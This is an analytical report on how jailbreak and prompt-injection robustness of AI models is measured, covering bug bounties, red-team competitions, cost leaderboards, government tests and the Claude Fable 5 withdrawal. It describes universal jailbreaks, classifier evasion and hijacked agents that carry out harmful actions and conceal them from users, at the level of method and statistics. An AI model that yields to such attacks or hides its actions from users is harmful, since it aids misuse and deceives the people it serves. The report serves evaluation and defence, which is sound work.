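A success rate of 4.4%, taken literally, leads to two opposite forecasts for the demonstration. If a jailbreak had an independent 4.4% chance of working on each question, the chance of it working on all eight would be about 1 in 70 billion, so nobody should have found a universal one. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 110 per person for each question. With 100 independent attempts per question at 4.4%, a participant would have had a 91% chance of passing all eight levels. About 1.2% of participants passed.

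Both forecasts fail because they assume that successes are independent. A jailbreak that works on one dangerous question is much more likely to work on another, which makes universal jailbreaks possible. Some questions are also far harder than others. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports passed the easiest question and only four passed the hardest, so extra attempts on the hardest question often achieved nothing.

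No single technique in the synthetic test got the model to answer all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protect against universal jailbreaks. In the demonstration, however, people found a universal jailbreak within a week. The synthetic test correctly showed that the classifiers stop most known attacks, but it was misleading about universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic most wanted to prevent.

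The rate may also have made the classifiers look slightly better than they were, because Anthropic chose the cut-offs that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false refusals. Participants in the demonstration could look for attacks that the dataset lacked.

The human attacks were not stronger on average either, but a bounty's outcome depends on the best attempt. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts from the first bounty, and only 0.5% succeeded against the prototype. Even without the classifiers, only 14% succeeded, partly because participants had often changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

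### The 2026 successor

Anthropic kept testing the original design with a bug bounty that offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks against the original design on that model, probably in this bounty. The attackers estimated that these took 27 hours each on average. Anthropic's shorter account, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions only one universal jailbreak of the original design.

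Attackers exploited the fact that one classifier in the old design read the model's answers without the questions. Anthropic replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads both together. To reduce computation, it then added a first stage that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

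In the next table, a high-risk break is a jailbreak that gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal break gets it to answer all eight.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
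| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk breaks per query, but it also faced the fewest queries. At the old design's rates, 198,000 queries would produce on average about 3.7 high-risk breaks and 1.1 universal jailbreaks. By chance, they would produce at most one high-risk break 12% of the time and no universal jailbreaks 32% of the time. The result is encouraging, but a system no better than the old one could have matched it with moderate luck.

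The two-stage system has a statistically stronger record. At the old rate, the chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries would have been only about 4%. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 4% figure assumes that new attackers resemble earlier ones, and these experts differed from them.

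Anthropic also changed the rules between tests. For the two newer systems, it replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for jailbreaks that answered only some questions. Participants had less reason to report these partial jailbreaks, so the count of high-risk jailbreaks could have fallen even if the classifiers had not improved.

The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for the old design in production, and the drop from that baseline is about a third.

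### What a bounty without a winner shows

If a company reports that attackers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, it has evidence that no easy one exists. How much more the evidence supports depends on what those hours consisted of.

None of the 183 participants in the first bounty won, which is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to 1.6% of similar people being able to win. In the public demonstration, one participant in 339 (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. At that rate, a group of 183 would have no winner 58% of the time. If we count hours instead, the demonstration had one success in 3,700 hours, and the chance of no success in the first bounty's 4,720 hours would be 28%. The first bounty's result therefore did not rule out what the demonstration found, even before allowing for the stricter prototype.

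Many short efforts by different people are not equivalent to one long effort. In the first bounty, active participants spent about 26 hours each on average, while the one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took its inventor 100 hours. A thousand people who each give up after a day may never find an attack that takes two weeks of continuous work. Total hours are also uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated theirs from usage logs and participants' reports, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

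Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the vast majority of questions in a subject, but the bounty required answers to all ten of its questions, so a jailbreak that answered nine would not have counted. They concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs reliable help with many steps in a row. They illustrate this with an attacker who gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and partial information otherwise. On that assumption, the chance of getting detailed answers to every step is 22% for three steps and 0.6% for ten. Someone who already knows nine of the ten steps has a 60% chance of getting the one answer they need, so a narrow jailbreak is much more useful to an expert than to a novice.

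A bounty also doesn't measure false refusals, which were frequent in the unbeaten prototype. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) addresses this by measuring attackers and ordinary users together. It compares 279,000 attacks from an online game, in which players try to trick AI systems, with data from benign users. The study found that instructions telling a model to protect itself can make its answers less useful even when it blocks nothing. A false refusal rate would miss that loss of usefulness. The study also found that developers can reduce the conflict between security and usefulness by limiting what an application does, combining several defences, and using defences that adapt.

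### Why 3% of attempts succeed and every model fails

Prompt injection competitions usually give a success rate as well as a count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition on Gray Swan's platform with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants hijacked every model at least once.

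The two results are consistent because each model faced so many attempts, about 21,000 on average. Opus 4.5 faced 12,000, and 0.5% of 12,000 is 60 successes. A model 20 times as robust, with an attack success rate of 0.025%, would still have had a 95% chance of failing at least once. The fact that every model failed therefore rules out only extremely low attack success rates.

A rate per attempt can also make the differences between models look larger than they are for a persistent attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.5, but participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13, a ratio of less than three. If the attempts on Opus had been spread evenly across scenarios and each had a 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken it in about 30. The successes were instead concentrated in a minority of scenarios, as they were in Anthropic's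 own tests of later models.

Gray Swan's counting method also affects the rates. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also concealed the harmful action from its user, though telling the user afterwards may do little to help if the agent has already sent money to a stranger. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Opus concealed it in 24% of the cases where it carried out the action, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts, four times its published rate.

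To make the comparison fair, Gray Swan hid the models' names and put the models in a different order for each participant, so people could not pick the one with the weakest reputation. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. But participants chose their own targets and differed widely in ability, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results.

It is safer to read Dziemian and colleagues' rates as what their participants achieved under generous conditions than as an upper bound. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the developers' separate classifiers were switched off wherever possible. Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because real attackers usually know less than the participants did. But the bound would hold only if no better attacker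 existed, and successes were still rising roughly in line with attempts.

### Skill, prizes and secrecy

In 2024, people had a clear advantage over automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues gave up to three experienced red-teamers half an hour each to get a model to comply with each of 240 harmful requests. Against three defences, the red-teamers succeeded on 52%, 75% and 88% of requests, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 8%, 10% and 68%. The people could use several turns of conversation and the programs only one, so the test did not isolate human skill. It did show that automated tests could rank defences wrongly. People broke a fourth defence on 70% of requests, more than the first, although its inventors had reported no successful automated attacks.

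That advantage has since narrowed. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that, after months of specialist development, a fully automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The best human attackers also use automation. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the same institute's red team sent one system thousands of automated prompts until it gave way, and got past the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Davies, who leads the team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that it has broken every frontier system it tested. A team this skilled may find more in six hours than beginners would in hundreds.

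Fewer people are also able and willing to attack AI models now that the work is harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that clever participants in the company's first contest, in 2024, could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. Models have improved since then, and attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. A fall in the number of successful attacks could therefore mean that models are safer, that fewer capable people took part, or both.

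Larger prizes are one way to keep such people interested. Gray Swan's contest in October and November 2026 offered $300,000, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios every week. Anthropic's first bounty paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, which is low pay for a specialist. In the public demonstration, Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day, and the first participants passed all eight levels on the sixth. The money may have helped, but participants also had more time to learn. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

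The terms of OpenAI's biology bounties have changed from round to round. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set a ten-level challenge for its ChatGPT agent. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Getting all ten answered with several prompts would earn $10,000, so a universal jailbreak was worth $15,000 more than a collection of narrow ones. The GPT-5.5 round, in April 2026, had five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme private and continuous and raised the main reward to $50,000. Fewer questions make a win easier and a larger prize attracts more effort, so even a complete list of winners would not show whether the models were getting safer.

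Secrecy makes the results even harder to use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) places all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Unless OpenAI announces a result, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody won or somebody won and may not say so. OpenAI could keep the jailbreaks secret and still publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of questions they answered, as Anthropic did in 2025.

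### The case for paying attackers

Bounties bring in attacks that nobody had thought to put on a list, and these can be used to improve the lists. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against all the models. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A static test set built only from attacks that beat weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. Only people who keep attacking the strongest models can supply the attacks that such a set lacks.

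In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports both a live bug bounty for coding, computer use and other tools and two benchmarks of attacks from earlier Gray Swan competitions. This bounty tests the model without the product's classifiers, whereas the Constitutional Classifiers bounties tested the complete system.

The other main benefit is that a developer can repair what participants find. The first bounty exposed the software error that let text through after a warning, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed. Red-teaming the old design led Anthropic to the exchange classifier, which had fewer than half as many high-risk breaks per query as the old design. If the bounty takes place before release, as Anthropic's did for Claude Fable 5, the developer can repair flaws before the public can exploit them.

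Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute support bug bounties for AI safeguards for the same reason that software companies reward reports of ordinary vulnerabilities. The comparison is only partly right, because retraining a classifier against one jailbreak may not stop similar ones.

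Repairs also depend on the developer's willingness to make them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. His organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several companies before release. He finds that these companies listen, but dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not promise to act.

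## Independent tests that measure the attacker's cost

An attack success rate measures how often attackers succeed with a given amount of effort. A tester can instead decide what counts as breaking a safeguard and measure how much money, time or skill an attacker needs to do it. The hours that people spent on Anthropic's bounties were a rough measure of this kind. Such measurements could also give buyers and governments a common scale for comparing safeguards. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models.

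### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks models by how much it costs to break their safeguards (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers built 1,500 attacks by combining 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. A program drew 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The researchers ran all 1,500 against each of four models through the developers' ordinary programming interfaces. Nobody revised an attack after seeing a reply, so the attack set was static, though very large.

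The researchers generated the harmful requests mainly with a language model and then reviewed them, ending with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain (54 of 72), which is what FAR.AI means by breaking a model "reliably". A model "held" if none of the 1,500 combinations met this threshold in any domain. An attack that worked on 50 of the 72 chemical requests would not have counted, though it could be very useful to an attacker.

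| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But many of the 63 successes against Grok could be variations on one idea, and a real attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

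cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × a correction for near-duplicates.

The attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. A combination that passes gets about 100 attempts in all, enough to show with reasonable confidence that it is universal. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, a combination needs 20 attempts on average, one combination in 50 is universal and the correction is 1.5. The expected cost is then $0.02 × 20 × 50 × 1.5 = $30.

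The second estimate ranks the models in the same order but gives different prices. Breaking Grok costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and breaking Gemini costs between $307 and $581, so the claim that both models broke for under $300 is true only of the simple average. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyberattacks as the cheapest domain in which to break Grok, at $24, but in the second estimate they are the most expensive of the four domains in which it broke. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence about which model is easier to break than about the price.

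Those ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The expert's combinations didn't produce one for Grok in biology either, so the announcement is wrong to say that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain.

### What "more than $14,000" means

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. The researchers ran 1,000 random combinations without a success, then calculated how rare a working one would have to be for them to have missed it. The estimate comes from that calculation, not from a spending limit. At 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of combinations work, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need at least 333 on average.

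The cost table lists $14,200 both for Grok in biology and for Fable 5 in every domain. The figure therefore mainly reflects how far FAR.AI searched, and it can't be used to tell which of two unbroken models is stronger. It is also an average. If exactly one combination in 333 worked, one attacker in ten would find a working one within the first 35 tries, for about a tenth of the expected cost.

Scoring errors make the zeros a little less reassuring. When people checked 600 replies, they found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low for the same reason.

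The test also contained only harmful requests, so false refusals could not count against a model. When the researchers sent these requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's service blocked every one before the model wrote an answer.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. Version 1.0 requires a model to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack built from the listed techniques reliably gets usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. A model that fails it is open to attacks that its developer could have stopped with publicly described defences that competitors already use.

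This threshold is more defensible than xAI's 1 in 20 because it comes with a reason: if two companies can stop these attacks, the others can too. But it covers only static attacks. FAR.AI left out methods that revise an attack against a live model because they cost too much to run across so many combinations and requests, though it acknowledges that these methods work better against the strongest models. With more than 100 million possible combinations, it is hard to pass by memorising individual attacks, but a developer could still train its safeguards against the listed techniques without becoming much safer against new ones.

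FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as new models appear, but the July results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers more recent releases. In its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, the chance of a break within one attempt was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures don't measure what a determined attacker would have to spend.

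### Expert hours in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute measures an attacker's effort by how long its own experts take to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed models released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. The search took 10 minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

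Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the subjects companies defend most heavily. The institute found much less progress in other subjects, at some other companies and for open-weight models. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort each company put into its defences.

The 40-fold difference also reflects two kinds of work. The expert found and applied a publicly known weakness for the earlier model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. If someone published that jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes.

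Expert attackers can break models that withstood FAR.AI's test. In spring 2026, the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 combinations against GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. OpenAI had updated its safeguards in the meantime, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system, although the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

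The institute also found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI patched the jailbreaks it was told about, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI's bound applies to a random search through known techniques, while an expert searches more efficiently and can invent new ones.

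### American tests of agent hijacking

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured how much the results of a prompt injection test change when the attackers work harder. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark better than most models of the time. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British red-teamers then used some of the benchmark's office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

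The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's other three settings, including banking and travel, even though nobody had designed them for those settings. An attacker would therefore not have to repeat the work for every target.

In another experiment, CAISI tried to make the agent carry out five unwanted actions, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's files. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. As in Anthropic's tests, extra attempts had a limited effect because some targets were far harder than others. The extra 24 attempts take almost no effort for an attacker who can send the same email repeatedly.

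Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so these rates do not describe current agents. The jump from 11% to 81% is still a reason not to assume that a low success rate means attacks require a lot of effort. CAISI did not publish how many hours the new attacks took, so the experiment shows that effort raised the success rate but not how much effort another attacker would need.

### From attacker effort to expected harm

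Knowing how much effort an attack takes helps a developer set a safety target only if it can estimate how many people would make that effort. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a developer tries to show that its assistant keeps expected large-scale harm below a chosen threshold. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get them answered. The developer records each red-teamer's total of answered requests over time, adjusts the resulting curves for protections it tested separately, such as account bans, and extends them into a smooth trend.

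The developer also has to estimate how many people would try, how long they would persist, and how quickly it would notice and fix a working jailbreak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year seriously try to obtain dangerous help, and account bans stop four out of five who would otherwise succeed.

| How long they persist | People a year | Chance of success without bans | Expected successes without bans | Expected successes with bans |
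| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 700 | 1% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 20 hours | 250 | 8% | 20 | 4 |
| 100 hours | 50 | 40% | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 47 | 9.4 |

If each success has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills 100 people, 9.4 successes a year correspond to 0.094 expected deaths. A developer that tolerates 0.1 expected deaths a year would narrowly accept this risk.

Suppose one successful attacker posts the jailbreak online, and everyone who tries after that succeeds until the developer fixes it. About 2.7 people try each day. If the fix takes two days, about five more people will succeed, bringing the total above ten, the most the developer can tolerate. The developer would have to fix the jailbreak in about five hours to stay within that limit. People who had already given up might also come back, which would leave even less time.

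The example shows why a developer cannot rely only on the effort needed for the first jailbreak. The 50 people who keep going for 100 hours are 5% of the attackers but account for 43% of the successes. A red team that stopped after 20 hours would have no direct evidence about them, so the developer would have to extrapolate.

The number of attackers and their persistence are the least certain inputs, because developers can't survey people who are planning an attack. A developer can more easily measure its own response time. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, mitigates them and tests again, but it has to learn about them first. Gleave and his co-authors write that independent researchers may not feel safe reporting a jailbreak, because looking for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage policies and legal protections for security research may not apply.

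### Why the cost can fall

Inventing an attack is often expensive, while using it again is cheap. If development costs F, each use costs v and n people share the attack, the cost per person is

F/n + v.

If F is $100,000 and v is $300 (invented numbers again), the same safeguard costs a lone attacker $100,300 but costs each of 1,000 attackers only $400. A developer that publishes only the first figure will overstate its protection once the attack spreads. Ease of use also affects who can benefit. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a severity scale that takes ease of use into account.

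UK AISI reports that its automated attack found universal jailbreaks for about $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and $210 against the classifier that screened requests to GPT-5. Those prices exclude months of development by specialists. The attack also needed 660,000 queries against the first system and 800,000 against the second, from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost many accounts, so the low price partly reflects the test conditions.

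The measured effort also depends on the tester's skill. In FAR.AI's test of Grok, a random search needed about 16 combinations for each universal jailbreak, while the expert needed 1.3. For Gemini, the numbers were 56 and 2.2. The expert had not tailored the combinations to either model, so someone who did might need even fewer.

A tester's access also affects how long an attack takes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers unprotected versions of the company's models, details of the safeguards and live scores from its classifiers. This helps testers find weaknesses before criminals do, but the testers' hours may understate the time an outsider would need. A useful estimate would therefore state what the tester knew at the start, along with the time and money spent.

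*Risk Under Pressure* proposes measuring the attacker's effort in computation, because two attacks with the same number of queries can differ by orders of magnitude in how much computation they use. Computation is easier to compare across years than dollars, since hardware prices change. But it is a poor measure of a human attacker's effort, because a skilled person may think for days while using very little computing power.

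When nobody breaks a model, the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the search. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, or about 70 times FAR.AI's lower bound. If a search of that size found nothing, it would support a much higher bound, but only for attackers who use the same methods.

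## A case report: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model three days after releasing it. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safeguard classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company and the government gave very different accounts of how dangerous the jailbreak was, and that percentage does little to show which account is right.

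### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on June 9. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards, as do their 5.2 successors. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Before the release, outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak.

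That result doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, because even if one took 333 hours to find on average, 1,000 hours would still pass without one about 5% of the time. It is also little evidence against narrower jailbreaks. On release day, Davies wrote that his red team at the UK AI Security Institute had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps as an agent. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the team called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak.

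Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also found a way past the safeguards, and their report reached the government. According to an official cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on the morning of Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat.

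Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

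Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

### Two accounts of the same bypass

The government argued that the bypass removed the difference between Fable and Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a bypass that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A White House official said the National Security Agency had been consulted on Amazon's findings, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. If the bypass did give access to those abilities, the concern was serious, because Anthropic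 describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

Officials also blamed Anthropic for how it responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the company had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. He denied that the order was related to the company's earlier clashes with the government. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing Politico, reports that officials called export controls "a last resort".

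Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day. The company wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, all new releases would stop. That argument is sound if the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic thought, but it doesn't answer the government's claim that the bypass unlocked nearly everything.

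Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended, gives more detail. It acknowledges that in one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which the June 12 statement had not mentioned. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among those that could find the same vulnerabilities.

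This comparison is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour, though it comes from Anthropic alone. It shows that the particular results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but not what else the technique could have produced. Someone who gets past a safeguard with an easy task might be able to do the same with a hard one. Anthropic could check this by applying the technique to vulnerabilities that only Mythos can find, but it describes no such test.

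Anthropic also overstated its case in its June 12 statement when it wrote that the jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either benign answers or minor findings. Davies had reported malicious answers and malicious agent actions three days earlier, and CNAS notes that Anthropic described the British institute's jailbreak in its own model card for Fable 5. Anthropic may have judged those results to be minor too, but it did not explain this in the statement.

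CNAS criticises the government for having no established process for reproducing a reported jailbreak, testing it on other models and choosing a response proportionate to the risk. It does not take a side on how severe the bypass was. With such a process, the comparison with weaker models could have come before the order instead of after it. The repair took up to two and a half weeks, so Anthropic could meet the government's demand only by switching the model off. An established process might also have avoided that demand.

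### What the 99% counts

To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. That percentage is therefore a share of the uses of one known technique, not of all jailbreaks or all attempts to misuse Fable 5 for hacking.

Anthropic does not define a "case" or say how many it tested. Supporting a claim of over 99% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 299 independent cases with no failures, or 473 with one. The cases could be repetitions of one prompt, different rewordings of it, or the same request applied to different software. Which kind was tested matters because failures may cluster. If the technique fails on 99 of 100 programs but always works on the other one, that program has no protection against it.

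Anthropic also does not say how often the old safeguards stopped the technique, so readers can't tell how much the new classifier improved on them. It also does not say whether the test cases were separate from the examples used to train the classifier, which matters because a classifier can score very well on examples it has already seen and worse on new ones.

Variants of the technique are harder to assess. Anthropic aimed the classifier at a behaviour rather than a particular wording, which gives some reason to expect it to stop close variants. But the percentage covers only the reported technique, and nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone revised the attack after the new classifier blocked it, which is the first thing an adaptive attacker would do. The 99% figure is not evidence either way about entirely new techniques.

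Blocking a request also doesn't necessarily keep the answer from the user. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Unless the safeguards on Opus 4.8 stop the request, the user may get much the same help from the weaker model. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the original results were harmless. But the 99% measures how reliably the system withholds Fable's answer, and the security benefit depends on whether Fable can do something that Opus cannot.

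Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If so, the share of attempts that yield useful help is below 1%. Anthropic does not explain how it judged usefulness.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no false refusal rate from before or after the change. Even a small increase could affect many people, since programming is one of the model's main uses. If users sent 10 million harmless coding requests a day and the rate rose by 0.1 percentage points (both numbers invented), the classifier would interrupt 10,000 more requests each day. Sending these requests to Opus 4.8 is less disruptive than refusing them outright, but the user still loses the model they chose.

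Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and it doesn't include success rates, hours of testing or a description of the attackers. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so its approval would be some evidence that the safeguards are strong. But praise for both versions does not show that the new one is better. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for withdrawing the model depends even more on how serious Amazon's one bypass was.

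### How the safety margin works

Anthropic also defended Fable 5 by saying that the reported bypass had reached only the edge of what the classifiers block. The company deliberately makes them block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful), real harm starts at 70, and a certain disguise lowers any request's score by 15 points. With a cut-off at 60, a harmful request at 70 drops to 55 and gets through. With a cut-off at 30, the same disguised request is still blocked. The disguise now only lets through requests that would otherwise score between 30 and 45, most of which are harmless. To get a request that does real harm past the lower cut-off, an attacker needs a disguise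 that lowers its score by more than 40 points. But the lower cut-off also blocks harmless requests that score between 30 and 60.

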